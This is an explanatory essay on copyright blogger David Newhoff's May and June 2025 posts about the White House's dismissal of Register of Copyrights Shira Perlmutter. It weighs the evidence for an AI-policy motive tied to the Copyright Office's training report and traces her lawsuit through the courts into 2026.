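# David Newhoff on the 2025 dismissal of Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter

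## Newhoff, the Copyright Office and the events of May 2025

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, heads the US Copyright Office. On May 10, 2025, the White House dismissed her by email, one day after the Office released a report on training generative AI with copyrighted works. David Newhoff, who writes the copyright blog The Illusion of More, discussed the dismissal in two posts. In *The War on Smart Continues*, published May 13 (the May post), he called the AI report a likely catalyst for the firing and saw the affair as an attack on the purpose of copyright. About four weeks later, in *Questions But Not Chaos at the Copyright Office* (the June post), he stood by his general views but told readers that whichever explanation of the motive they favored was "probably mostly wrong."

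Together, the two posts make claims about why the White House acted, whether it had the power to, and what creators stood to lose. Events have since tested some of those claims. Perlmutter sued, and on September 10 the federal appeals court in Washington granted her an injunction pending appeal in the D.C. Circuit's *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025), which protects her position until the judges decide the appeal but doesn't settle who is right. On June 30, 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay for the time being, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* (2026). In early October 2026, Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reported that the administration was still urging the appeals court to let it remove her. It remains unsettled whether the email of May 10 legally removed Perlmutter, and Newhoff himself put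 "dismissal" in quotation marks in the June post.

### A copyright advocate, not a lawyer

Newhoff's profile at the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, lists the blog and a book, *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?* (2020). The book is about a photograph of Wilde that the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony took in 1882, and the Supreme Court case that followed over whether a picture made by a machine could be a person's creative work. The radio program Lost in the Stacks (2021) introduced him as "a writer and copyright advocate." He does not claim to have a law degree. In the June post he called himself "this layman" and found Perlmutter's legal allegations compelling, but said he did not know enough administrative law to guess how the government would answer them.

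He also takes a side in the argument over AI. In *Major Film Studios File Copyright Suit Against Midjourney*, which he wrote for The Illusion of More soon after the June post, he said he believed that generative AI does more social harm than good. But he had also criticized Carla Hayden, one of the officials the White House removed. In 2016, when she was new to running the Library of Congress, he objected to her sudden removal of an earlier Register, Maria Pallante. In a footnote to the May post, he says he would probably still disagree with Hayden over copyright.

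### The Office and the Library

The Copyright Office registers copyright claims and keeps the public record of copyright ownership. Applicants deposit copies of their works, and these deposits make up a significant part of the Library of Congress's collections, according to a news story excerpted on the blog Copyhype (2025).

The Office's other work is policy. Federal law requires the Register to conduct studies and advise Congress. The Office writes rules. Every three years, for instance, it considers exemptions to the ban on breaking digital locks, which requires it to judge whether a proposed use is likely to be lawful. It also helps form the government's position in major court cases, including the Supreme Court disputes over Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince and Google's copying of Oracle's software code.

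The Copyright Office is a department of the Library of Congress. The President nominates the Librarian of Congress, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The Librarian then appoints the Register under Title 17 of the US Code, which contains copyright law. Hayden appointed Perlmutter this way, as NISO's *Information Community Reacts to Firing of Register of Copyrights* (2025) recounts. The order of removals in May 2025 matters because the President has no direct role in choosing the Register. After Hayden's removal, the Library needed an acting Librarian before anyone there could lawfully replace Perlmutter, and the parties to the lawsuit disagree about who may name that person.

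On June 8, 2026, the House passed a bill by Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, that would end the President's power to choose the Librarian of Congress but give the President control over who becomes Register, according to Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026).

### Fair use and the training report

A copyright owner in the United States has a set of exclusive rights, the oldest of which is the right to make copies. Fair use is a defense for someone who copied without permission. Courts decide it case by case by weighing four factors in the Copyright Act, and no single factor automatically decides the outcome. Much of the argument is about whether a use is "transformative," meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose and does not merely substitute for the original.

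Training a generative model raises the issue because it involves copying. A developer first copies an enormous body of text, images or music into a dataset. The model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers set at random. The developer repeatedly runs examples through it, measures the error in its output, and slightly adjusts the numbers to reduce that error. The developer copies the works again during this training, and a finished model can sometimes reproduce passages it has memorized.

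The Copyright Office asked the public about all this in August 2023 and received more than 10,000 comments. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025), the training report, is the part of its answer that deals with developers' use of copyrighted works. The law firm alert Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026) goes through the Office's treatment of each factor, which comes to this:

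| Factor | What a court asks | The Office's view of AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Is the use commercial? Does it serve a new purpose? | Training on a large and diverse dataset may be transformative, especially for research or analysis. The case weakens where the output competes with the originals. |
| Nature of the work | Is the copied work creative or factual, published or unpublished? | Copying creative or unpublished works counts against the developer. Training sets usually mix creative and factual material. |
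| Amount used | How much of the work did the copier take? | Developers often copy whole works, which counts against them unless the purpose justifies it. |
| Effect on the market | Does the use cost the owner sales or license fees? | Harm can include lost sales, lost licensing income and a flood of competing AI output. |

The last entry in the table is the most contested. The Office reasoned that AI output might hurt authors by diluting the market even when it doesn't resemble any particular author's book or song. Lowenstein Sandler notes that this idea is not in the text of the Copyright Act and that controlling case law has not clearly adopted it. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs* went further, objecting that no court had ever endorsed the theory. However, a judge had raised a similar concern on May 1, eight days before the Office released the training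 report. Judge Vince Chhabria was hearing arguments in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors whose books Meta had used for training. He agreed that Meta's use was highly transformative, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories in May 2025* (2025). But he also told Meta's lawyers that the company was changing, "you might even say obliterating, the market for that person's work," according to a news account excerpted by Copyhype.

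The Office concluded that several stages of AI development involve copying that infringes copyright unless it is fair use. It declined to say how any particular case should be decided, but observed that various uses of copyrighted works in training are likely to be transformative. Whether they are also fair depends on which works the developer used, where they came from, for what purpose, and what controls limit the model's output. A model for analysis or research is unlikely to produce substitutes for the works it was trained on. But making commercial use of "vast troves" of copyrighted works to produce expressive material that competes with them "goes beyond established fair use boundaries," the Office wrote, especially where the developer got the works illegally. Illegal access was an issue in a suit by authors against Anthropic. That July, Judge William Alsup said the company might have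 downloaded as many as seven million books from pirate sites.

The Office thought government intervention in licensing was premature, since developers and rights holders were already making deals in fields such as popular music and stock photography. It saw serious drawbacks in a compulsory license, under which the law sets the price and owners cannot refuse, because such terms become embedded in an industry and are hard to undo. It also disliked requiring owners to opt out of training, because it considered this inconsistent with the principle that copying requires consent. If the market failed for certain kinds of work, the Office suggested considering extended collective licensing, in which an authorized body negotiates for a whole sector but individual owners may still choose to license separately.

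Commentators tended to put the findings more starkly. Epstein Becker Green's *Copyright Infringement Liability for Generative AI Training* (2025) said the training report made the case for infringement where developers use works without permission. The law professor Dennis Crouch (2025), in *Transformative Changes*, read it as concluding that many current industry practices probably fall outside fair use. Crouch's reading is defensible, given how developers of the large commercial models obtained their data, but the Office attached more conditions than either summary suggests. Newhoff was broadly right when he wrote in the May post that a document of this kind would offer guidance "without necessarily choosing sides."

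The Office's analysis does not bind courts, but judges may follow it where they find it persuasive. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* filed a copy and urged the court to defer to it, so both sides had reason to care what it contained. The Office released the text in May 2025 as a "pre-publication version" and promised a final version soon, with no substantive changes. The final version had still not appeared when Lowenstein Sandler wrote in July 2026.

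### From the first dismissal to the June post

The events that Newhoff was interpreting took two weeks.

- May 8, 2025, a Thursday. President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, in the evening. Newhoff put the time at around seven o'clock.
- May 9. The Copyright Office released the training report, citing inquiries from Congress and interest from stakeholders. Price (2025), in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Prepublication Version of Report*, reproduced the Office's notice the next day and gave the length as 113 pages. The copyright lawyer Aaron Moss (2025) notes that pre-publication versions are not standard practice at the Office, and he thought the timing deliberate.
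- May 10. The White House's deputy director of personnel dismissed Perlmutter by email, as Kate Knibbs, in *No One Is in Charge at the US Copyright Office*, reported for WIRED.
- May 12. By this date the administration had put forward three lawyers from the Justice Department: Todd Blanche as acting Librarian, Paul Perkins as acting Register and Brian Nieves as acting Deputy Librarian. Newhoff, relaying a WIRED story, wrote that Perkins and Nieves had gone to the Library that day and had been turned away.
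- May 13. Newhoff published the May post, a date that the Substack page of Newhoff (2025) confirms.
- May 22. Perlmutter sued Blanche, Perkins, Trump, the Executive Office of the President and two White House personnel officials, Sergio Gor and Trent Morse. The docket in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transmission of the Notice of Appeals* (2025) shows that on the same day she asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure to restore her to the post at once.

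Newhoff mistakenly called Blanche an assistant attorney general. Blanche was Deputy Attorney General, the second-ranking official in the Justice Department, and had defended Trump at the 2024 criminal trial in New York. PetaPixel's *Democrats and Republicans Unwilling to Hand Copyright Office to Big Tech* (2025) adds that Nieves had been a lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee, where he worked on investigations of large technology companies. Newhoff also repeated a social media claim that staff of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had come to the Copyright Office and been refused entry. He attributed the claim properly, but it is much weaker evidence than the rest.

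The June post most likely dates from between June 6 and the middle of the month. In it Newhoff mentions "this past week's fireworks between Musk and Trump," who fell out in public on June 5, and it comes two places before the blog's post about the suit that Disney and Universal filed against the image generator Midjourney on June 11. The gap between the May and June posts affects how much weight each deserves, because Newhoff had more to work from by June. He wrote the May post three days after the email to Perlmutter, using press stories and social media. By the time of the June post he had her complaint and colleagues' accounts of the May 28 hearing at which a judge refused the restraining order.

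## Was AI policy the motive?

Newhoff's case for an AI motive takes up only a few paragraphs of the May post on The Illusion of More. He doesn't lay it out step by step, but it has five parts:

1. AI developers were lobbying, in the press and with the administration, to have training treated as fair use in every case.
2. They also argued that beating China in AI was too important to let copyright get in the way.
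3. The President was close to the technology industry, and his kind of nationalism made him receptive to talk of China.
4. The Copyright Office was about to publish a report that threatened the developers' position.
5. The report was therefore "a likely catalyst in Trump's desire to fire Perlmutter."

The fourth step needs explaining because Newhoff also expected the report to be balanced. The developers wanted blanket permission, so they could have found even a balanced report unwelcome if it made fair use depend on the facts of each case. Maria Pallante, the former Register who now runs the Association of American Publishers, told Publishers Weekly that the report had something for each side. She expected copyright owners to object to parts of its analysis of transformative use.

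Newhoff hedged with "likely," and he also wrote that the move against the Copyright Office "may be solely about the reports on AI." The plural matters a little, because the Office had already published two other parts of its study, in July 2024 and January 2025. Perlmutter had expected to release a fourth that summer, according to her lawyers' filing at the Supreme Court, Democracy Forward's *Opposition to Application for a Stay* (2025). Anyone who disliked the Office's work on AI therefore had reasons to want a new Register even after the training report was out.

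Newhoff had also taken part in the argument by answering the Office's questions about AI and publishing his answers on The Illusion of More. He argued that a technology that threatens authorship cannot promote the progress of authorship, so developers should not have a fair use defense for training such a technology. His position is nearly as sweeping as the developers', in the opposite direction. In the May post, he dismissed the China argument as having no merit without explaining why.

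### Which came first, the report or the dismissal?

People who connected the report with the dismissal were often making different claims:

- **Publication caused the dismissal.** The White House saw the report on Friday and dismissed Perlmutter on Saturday because of it. Had she held the report back, she would have kept her job that weekend.
- **The expected contents caused the dismissal.** Someone with influence at the White House knew roughly what was coming and wanted her gone, whatever the publication date.
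- **The dismissal was already coming and caused the early publication.** Perlmutter, or her staff, released the report while they still could. This leaves open why the White House wanted her out.

Newhoff attributed Perlmutter's dismissal to what the Copyright Office's AI report was expected to say, writing that the "pending" report had made developers anxious. Because the Office does not normally release pre-publication drafts, he thought it had hurried this one out "ahead of the anticipated firing of the Register." He thanked Perlmutter for getting the Office's view on record while more than 40 lawsuits about AI training were before the courts, which implies that he thought she had chosen to publish while she still could. He said he had been so sure since the election that these firings were coming that he almost drafted the post in advance.

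The two views are compatible, because fear of the report could have led to Perlmutter's dismissal, and she could have released the report because she expected to be dismissed. The Office had been working on the study since 2023, so developers had plenty of warning. Suppose an official decides in early May to remove her to stop or soften the third part. She hears about it, or guesses when the President dismisses Hayden on Thursday evening, and on Friday she releases what she has. The dismissal email arrives on Saturday.

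Suppose instead that the official wanted Perlmutter out because Hayden appointed her, and had never heard of the report. Perlmutter would still have had the same reason to hurry its release, and the email would still have arrived one day after publication. The timing is therefore very weak evidence of the motive. It would be much stronger evidence if the Office had fixed the release date long before, or if there were evidence that the White House made its decision after reading the report. Publication may also have hastened an email that somebody already planned to send.

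There is decent evidence that the Office hurried to release the report. Anonymous sources close to the Office told Publishers Weekly they thought it more likely that Perlmutter had heard she would be dismissed and ordered the release to get the report into the public record. The text was also incomplete and lacked some citations, which suggests haste even if the sources are wrong. Moss (2025), in *Five Takeaways from the Copyright Office’s Controversial New AI Report*, also thought it more likely that the Office raced to publish than that the report triggered the dismissal. He thought the Office wanted the report out before a change of leadership could delay or derail it, which doesn't require Perlmutter to have known about her own dismissal. *The May Massacre*, on the law blog IP & Media Law Updates, similarly asked whether the staff feared that a new Librarian would demand changes. Hayden's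 removal as Librarian the night before the release would have been reason enough for that fear.

The Office said it released the report because of inquiries from Congress and interest from stakeholders. Those reasons may also be true, but they do not explain why the report came out on that particular Friday with citations missing.

### Thiel, Yarvin and the cultural institutions

Newhoff opened the May post with a much larger theory. He was increasingly convinced that Trump was a "mindless wrecking ball" set in motion by "cyberlibertarians" such as the investor Peter Thiel. He thought they were inspired by Curtis Yarvin, a writer who wants to replace democracy with government run like a company, and that they aimed to ruin the country and build "techno-feudalist" corporate zones on what was left. Near the end he added that if this was the plan, wrecking the creative economy and letting AI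 developers build whatever they liked without oversight would both fit it.

Almost any destructive act would fit a plan that large. Newhoff cites what these men have openly said they want, which is evidence of their opinions, but he doesn't name anything that Thiel or Yarvin did about the Library of Congress or the Copyright Office.

His claim about cultural institutions has more support, at least for Hayden. He grouped her removal with the takeover of the Kennedy Center, cuts to federal arts funding and the deletion of historical material from government websites. The White House itself gave a cultural reason for dismissing her. According to IP & Media Law Updates, the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that Hayden had done "quite concerning things" in pursuit of diversity programs and had put inappropriate books in the library for children. The blog notes that the Library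 is a research library and doesn't admit children under 16. Newhoff attributed the charge about books to Hayden's dismissal email, probably by mistake, since Moss describes that email as two sentences long.

None of this is evidence about Perlmutter. Newhoff wrote that Hayden's removal pleased the nationalists, while Perlmutter's pleased what he called the President's "Big Tech patrons." He then described the two removals together as an attack on the constitutional purpose of copyright. They may have had a common purpose, but his evidence for one is the administration's general behavior.

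### Evidence for an AI motive

Newhoff cited no documents for his claim about lobbying, but such documents exist, and one supports his case more than anything in his May post. In March 2025 the administration was collecting comments for a national AI plan. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that manages about $45 billion, asked that neither the Copyright Office nor any other agency release guidance on the subject until the plan was finished. Publishers Weekly quotes the firm as adding that any report by appointees of an earlier administration was "unlikely to reflect the current administration’s policy preferences."

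About two months before the dismissal, a powerful investor was urging the government to delay the Copyright Office's guidance. That supports Newhoff's view that the expected contents mattered. But asking to delay guidance is very different from asking to dismiss the Register, and there is no evidence that anyone in the White House acted on the request.

OpenAI also took part in the consultation. It asked for a right to train on copyrighted material so that the United States could keep its lead over China, according to Axios' *AI copyright report sparks new fight* (2025). Newhoff therefore described the developers' two main arguments correctly. But the News/Media Alliance, which represents newspaper and magazine publishers, also lobbied the administration, saying that developers should get consent and pay.

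On April 11, Jack Dorsey, the founder of Twitter, posted "Delete all IP law," and Elon Musk replied "I agree." Musk was running DOGE for the President at the time and had his own AI company, xAI, so he had access to Trump and stood to gain from weaker copyright. His reply shows that he held an extreme view of intellectual property, but it doesn't mention Perlmutter or her Office, and it is not evidence that he raised either with the President.

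Representative Joe Morelle of New York, the top Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library, linked the dismissal to AI policy the day it happened. In Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Morelle’s Statement on Abrupt Firing of Shira Perlmutter, Register of Copyrights* (2025), he called it "surely no coincidence" that Trump had acted less than a day after Perlmutter refused to "rubber-stamp" Musk's efforts to mine copyrighted works for AI training. Two days later, Fortune ran the accusation in the headline of Nolan's *Trump sacked Copyright Office director* (2025).

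Morelle's only evidence for the motive was the timing. If Perlmutter published early because she expected to lose her job, his argument is much weaker, but Newhoff's still holds. Morelle's wording also suggests that Musk had wanted something from the Copyright Office and that Perlmutter had refused, but Morelle offered no evidence for this.

Perlmutter alleges that the President removed her because he disagreed with the report. She has called it retaliation for advice she gave Congress, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Asks Supreme Court to Let Him Fire Copyright Office Chief* reports, and has pointed to his later statements as evidence of the disagreement. Her allegation deserves attention because she was at the center of events, but she knows first-hand why her Office published the report when it did, not why others decided to dismiss her. Trump's later statements could show that he disliked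 the report's conclusions without showing that he knew of them on May 10. The appeals court judges who ruled for her took the allegation seriously, but they were not deciding whether it was true.

### A campaign before the report, and a revolt after it

At least one group was calling for Perlmutter's removal before the report appeared. In late April, Tom Jones of the American Accountability Foundation, a conservative nonprofit, told the Daily Mail that Trump should "show Carla Hayden and Shira Perlmutter the door." The group objected to Hayden's "woke, anti-trump" positions and accused her of promoting the "trans-ing" of children, according to Townhall's *Days After Firing Librarian of Congress*.

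Newhoff quoted Jones in the May post, but mainly to ridicule the idea that America could lead in intellectual property while driving away its talent. He did not consider that Jones might have supplied a competing explanation, that the White House removed the Library's leadership for political reasons and dismissed Perlmutter along with Hayden. Copyright still figures in this explanation, because Jones also wanted an "America First agenda" for intellectual property. It is hard to guess whether he meant freeing American AI developers to compete with China or protecting American authors from those developers. Like Andreessen Horowitz, Jones made a public demand, and it is unclear whether anyone at the White House acted on it.

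The replacements complicate the question in a different way. The Verge, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *Elon Musk’s apparent power play at the Copyright Office completely backfired*, reported that the men chosen to take over were unfriendly or even hostile to the technology industry. Blanche was overseeing the Justice Department's case for remedies against Google's search business, and a lobbyist told The Verge that he was "there to stick it to tech." Nieves had helped investigate large technology companies for a House committee. Perkins had prosecuted fraud.

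The Verge's explanation was that conservative media companies, which own valuable copyrights, and populist Republicans had spent the weekend lobbying furiously. They were angry that Silicon Valley had apparently persuaded Trump to dismiss someone who had just criticized AI companies. Mike Davis, who advised Trump on antitrust and ran the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, protested on the record. Like Newhoff, he bluntly rejected the China argument, saying that America didn't have to "steal content" to compete. He also said that big platforms making money from everyone's work was the opposite of fair use.

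The Verge's sources were nonetheless convinced that the technology industry was behind the dismissal, and that Musk and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had led a power play to remove an obstacle to free training data. In their account, the industry got Perlmutter out and then lost the fight over who would replace her. These sources may have been repeating what everyone around them assumed, and the article cites no conversation or message in which Musk or Sacks asked for the dismissal.

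The dates also cast doubt on the story of a weekend revolt. The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025) says that the President designated Blanche and then directed him to remove Perlmutter. If that is the right order, anger over her dismissal can't explain why Trump chose Blanche. An appeals court opinion attached to the same filing puts Blanche's appointment after the email to Perlmutter, which would leave time for the lobbying. Either way, Newhoff's third step was too simple. Trump was close both to technology executives and to people who wanted to restrain them, and by Monday the second group's candidates nominally held the jobs.

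### The government has given no reason

The administration could have cleared up some of this by explaining the dismissal. Perlmutter received a two-sentence email saying that her position was terminated, effective immediately, and thanking her for her service. Axios noted two days later that the administration had not commented directly on the report. Futurism's *Copyright and Wrong* argued that without a clear explanation it was hard to imagine AI had played no part. Many people reasoned this way that week, but the lack of an explanation is also consistent with a political purge.

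The government's later court filings don't explain why Perlmutter was removed. In the facts section of its October 2025 application to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice mentions that she had released the report the day before her removal and that she attributes her removal to the President's disagreement with it. The department neither disputes her explanation nor offers another. The Department of Justice's *Reply in Support of Application for Stay* (2025), filed in November, argues at length that the President had the power to remove her but never says why he used it. In October 2026, the administration argued that a Supreme Court ruling protecting Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook did not entitle Perlmutter to remain in office, according to Law360.

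This silence is weaker evidence than it looks. The government's lawyers had no need to give a reason, because they argue that none is required to remove a Register. Giving one might also have helped Perlmutter, who argues in part that the President punished her for advising Congress. Still, the White House explained Hayden's removal to reporters almost at once, citing diversity programs and children's books, and it gave no such explanation for Perlmutter's.

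The lawsuit may never settle whether AI policy was the motive. When the Supreme Court let Perlmutter stay in June 2026, it stressed that it was not ruling on the merits, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026). The D.C. Circuit had scheduled written arguments in the appeal through October 30, 2026. In the trial court, both sides had asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. If the judge can decide the case on who had the power to remove her, he may not need to consider the motive.

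An AI motive is plausible on this evidence, and better supported than Newhoff made it look in May. The Andreessen Horowitz letter shows that people with influence wanted the Copyright Office to keep quiet about AI, and The Verge found insiders who blamed the industry. But the only evidence that this wish led to the order to dismiss Perlmutter is the belief of anonymous sources and her own allegation. Newhoff's phrase "a likely catalyst" was somewhat too strong for the evidence he had.

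### "Pick your favorite narrative"

By early June he had reached a similar view. He opened his June post by explaining that he had written nothing since May 13 because caution mattered more than keeping up with every rumor, "of which there are plenty." He said all the talk about Big Tech's role and the timing of the report was speculation.

Newhoff then went through the narratives in circulation and concluded that whichever one you favor is "probably mostly wrong." In one, technology interests had used their influence with Trump to quash or amend the report. In another, "tech" really meant Musk, whose wish to abolish intellectual property had put him in conflict with right-wing media companies that had copyrights to protect. The Verge had reported something close to this second account. Musk and Trump had since fallen out in public.

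Newhoff still wrote that the report's release a day before the dismissal supported the theory that technology interests wanted to suppress it. His own account in May gives a reason to doubt this. If Perlmutter rushed the report out because she expected to lose her job, the timing shows that she was worried about what would happen to it. She may well have been right to worry, but her fear isn't evidence of what the White House intended.

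By the June post, Newhoff had a rival account to consider, in which Trump's own allies were fighting each other over copyright, and he no longer claimed to know which version was likeliest. No new fact had ruled out an AI motive since the earlier post. He had first treated the report as the probable catalyst, but it was now part of one story among several. The June post doesn't mention Thiel, Yarvin or techno-feudalism.

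Newhoff also said that he stood by the "general views" of the May post, but did not list them. They can hardly include much confidence about Big Tech's role, which he had just called speculation. They most likely include his belief that the administration was hostile to cultural institutions and his objection to its interference in the Copyright Office, whose normal, nonpartisan work he still wanted restored. He had been similarly careful about motive once before, when Hayden removed Register Pallante in 2016. In The Illusion of More's *With Register Pallante Out, What Now?*, he suggested a split over copyright policy or internal politics, and allowed that the real factors "may never be publicly known."

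## Could the White House dismiss the Register?

In his May post, Newhoff wrote that a president "doesn't necessarily have the authority" to fire people at the Library or the Copyright Office, because they work for the legislature. By June he had read Perlmutter's complaint and was more specific. He accepted that the President may dismiss the Librarian of Congress, but thought it uncertain whether the President may also choose who runs the Library until the Senate confirms a successor.

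The June answer describes the lawsuit better. The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that nobody disputes a president's power to remove a Librarian at will, and that Andrew Jackson and Abraham Lincoln both did so. Both sides also accept that a lawful Librarian could dismiss Perlmutter without giving a reason, since no statute protects her job. She argues that the people who tried to dismiss her lacked the power to do it.

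### Perlmutter's argument

Perlmutter (2025), in *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, reasons as follows:

1. The Library of Congress is not an executive agency. Congress has designated it as part of the legislative branch, and its staff do confidential research for members of Congress.
2. The President therefore could not make Blanche acting Librarian. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets a president fill some vacant posts temporarily without the Senate, but only in an "Executive agency." Under the Library's own rules, the acting Librarian is Robert Newlen, the interim Principal Deputy Librarian, who has worked there for more than 40 years.
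3. Only a lawful Librarian can dismiss a Register. Congress gave the Librarian the power to appoint one, and where a statute doesn't mention removal, the power to remove belongs to whoever appoints.
4. Neither Trump nor Blanche is lawfully the Librarian. Perlmutter's dismissal therefore has no effect, and Perkins never became acting Register.

Newhoff summarized this accurately in the June post, apart from slightly misquoting the complaint's line about "Congress's library." He also understood that Perlmutter was not contesting Hayden's removal. Her complaint describes the removal but doesn't ask the court to undo it, although the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of lawsuits, lists it among the things she challenges.

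### The government's replies

In October 2025, the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the injunction protecting Perlmutter. In that request, it set out at length the counterarguments that Newhoff had said he couldn't anticipate.

The Department of Justice's main reply is that the Register "wields executive power." It argues that an office belongs to the branch whose work it does, regardless of the office's name or where Congress placed it. The Register writes rules on registration and decides individual applications. She can seek fines from owners who fail to deposit copies of their works, and she meets foreign governments about copyright. She also gives legal rulings that bind the Copyright Royalty Board, which sets rates for certain licenses required by law. Perlmutter stresses that she advises Congress, but the department answers that she also advises federal agencies and the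 courts, and that executive agencies send Congress thousands of reports a year.

If the Library is in the executive branch, the government's other conclusions follow fairly easily. The Library then counts as an "independent establishment," one of the three kinds of executive agency in the vacancies act, and Trump could name Blanche to run it. Blanche could then dismiss Perlmutter, and the department says he did so by appointing Perkins in her place. On this account, it doesn't matter much whether the White House's May 10 email was a valid dismissal by itself.

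The department also argues, as a fallback, that if there is no Librarian and the President cannot name an acting one, the Constitution must let him dismiss the Register directly. Otherwise, it says, she would exercise executive power without answering to anyone, and the Senate could keep her in office indefinitely by refusing to confirm a new Librarian.

Finally, the department says that even if the dismissal was unlawful, a court cannot put Perlmutter back in office while the case continues. It cites Supreme Court decisions going back to 1888 for the rule that courts do not issue injunctions over the removal of public officers. The traditional remedy is back pay.

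The government's best point is that if the Library were purely legislative, Hayden might have had no power to appoint Perlmutter. The Constitution allows Congress to let "Heads of Departments" appoint lesser officials, and the Supreme Court has described a department as a free-standing body in the executive branch. The government can also cite the D.C. Circuit, which in 2024 called the Library "squarely a component of the Executive Branch" in its work as a copyright regulator.

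But the Library could be executive for constitutional purposes and still fall outside the vacancies act. Congress chose the definitions in that statute, and in the same title of the US Code it repeatedly lists the Library of Congress separately from "Executive agency." The department replies that Congress often repeats itself, and that courts should give "executive branch" its ordinary meaning. Redundancy could plausibly explain one or two of these listings, but the D.C. Circuit found about a dozen. In 2012, the same court held that "Executive agency," as used in a civil service law, plainly did not include the Library. Perlmutter has the stronger argument on this point, and it may be enough to defeat Blanche's appointment.

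The department's fallback argument is harder to judge. In June 2025, D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about a similar claim in a case about the head of the Inter-American Foundation, a small government grant-maker. Judge Gregory Katsas thought that the President probably could neither remove the foundation's head himself nor name the board member who approved her removal. Judge Neomi Rao dissented, and the department now relies on her opinion. The department also warns that nobody could supervise the Register, but this overlooks Newlen, who on Perlmutter's account is lawfully running the Library. The President didn't choose him, though, so pointing to Newlen doesn't fully answer a concern about accountability to the President.

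### Three refusals in the trial court

Timothy Kelly, the trial judge, refused Perlmutter an emergency order three times in 2025 without deciding who was right. To get such an order, she normally had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that the court could not put right at the end of the case, and Kelly thought she had not shown it.

The judge refused the temporary restraining order on May 28. Newhoff wasn't at the hearing, but colleagues who were there told him the judge had stressed that the harm would fall on the Office, not on Perlmutter herself. They also said the judge found it compelling that Congress had not intervened, and called the Library a "unicorn" because it serves both the legislature and the executive.

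Newhoff was right that the ruling depended on harm. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Kelly considered both Perlmutter's loss of her right to do her job and the alleged damage to the Library and the Copyright Office, and found neither serious enough. Newhoff's account could leave readers thinking that Kelly accepted that the Office would be harmed and objected only that the wrong party was complaining. Kelly's written order refers only to the reasons he gave aloud, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the remarks about Congress and the unicorn.

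In June Perlmutter asked for a preliminary injunction to protect her until Kelly decided the case. At the July 23 hearing, her lawyer suggested that Trump had "sought to sideline her" to stop her advising Congress on AI training, according to the running summaries in Law360's *Perlmutter v. Blanche et al*. The government had argued that the Office could manage without her. Kelly agreed and denied her motion on July 30. He wrote that she had not shown that the Office would "grind to a halt without her," as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US District Judge denies Shira Perlmutter's preliminary injunction motion*.

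Kelly relied heavily on the Supreme Court's order in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), which let the President keep dismissed members of two federal boards out of office while they sued. The justices reasoned that the government usually risks more harm if a removed officer keeps exercising executive power than a wrongly removed officer does if she can't do her work. Perlmutter appealed the next day and asked Kelly for an injunction during the appeal. Publishers Weekly's *On third attempt copyright chief again denied injunctive relief* reported that he refused again on August 20.

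### The appeals court's injunction

After earlier setbacks in court, Perlmutter won a 2–1 ruling from the D.C. Circuit on September 10, 2025. The order barred Blanche, Perkins, two White House personnel officials and the Executive Office of the President from interfering with her work. It did not cover Trump himself, because courts generally may not issue an injunction against a president over official duties.

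Judge Florence Pan explained the majority's reasons in an opinion that Judge Michelle Childs joined. She thought the dismissal was probably unlawful, and she accepted Perlmutter's main points about the vacancies act and the Librarian's power to remove a Register. She also went further than Perlmutter's complaint, which asked for protection unless "a lawfully appointed Librarian" decided to remove her. Pan wrote that only a Senate-confirmed Librarian could do so. On that view Newlen could not dismiss Perlmutter either, which makes the government's objection about accountability somewhat stronger.

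Pan disagreed with Kelly mainly over harm. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court had said that losing a government job does not normally justify emergency relief, but it left room for a "genuinely extraordinary situation." Pan thought Perlmutter's situation qualified because the President had allegedly reached into the legislative branch to remove an official over her advice to Congress, which Pan compared to trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk. She also thought the Register probably did not exercise substantial executive power, so *Wilcox* did not control. And Perlmutter seemed to still be doing the job, so removing her would cause more disruption than leaving her in place.

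The training report therefore mattered more to this ruling than to the complaint. Perlmutter's two legal claims would be the same if the Copyright Office had never studied AI, but Pan relied on the alleged retaliation to explain why the harm was irreparable. For most of the opinion, Pan was careful to call it an allegation, and wrote that it would be a "grave intrusion" into Congress's powers if Perlmutter proved it. But in one sentence she went further, writing that Perlmutter could likely establish that "the President’s disapproval of her work in service of Congress" had motivated the removal.

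The two federal judges' view supports the AI motive Newhoff suggested in May. But it is a prediction made before any trial, and Pan cited little evidence for it beyond the timing and Trump's later statements.

Judge Justin Walker dissented. He thought the Register plainly exercised executive power and that *Wilcox* covered any officer who did, even one who exercised less of it than others. He did not argue that the dismissal was lawful. He thought the question didn't affect the outcome, because the Supreme Court had been willing to assume in *Wilcox* that the removals were wrongful. So none of the three judges defended the White House's claim that it had removed Perlmutter lawfully.

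The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the matter on October 1. Both sides had asked Kelly to decide the case without a trial. He had planned a hearing for November 4 but canceled it because of the federal government shutdown.

### The Supreme Court's two rulings on removal

The government took the case to the Supreme Court on October 27. On November 26 the justices put off a decision until they had ruled on two other removals, according to SCOTUSblog's docket, *Blanche v. Perlmutter* (2025). Amy Howe's *Supreme Court defers decision* (2025) reports that Justice Clarence Thomas would have granted the government's request at once but did not explain why.

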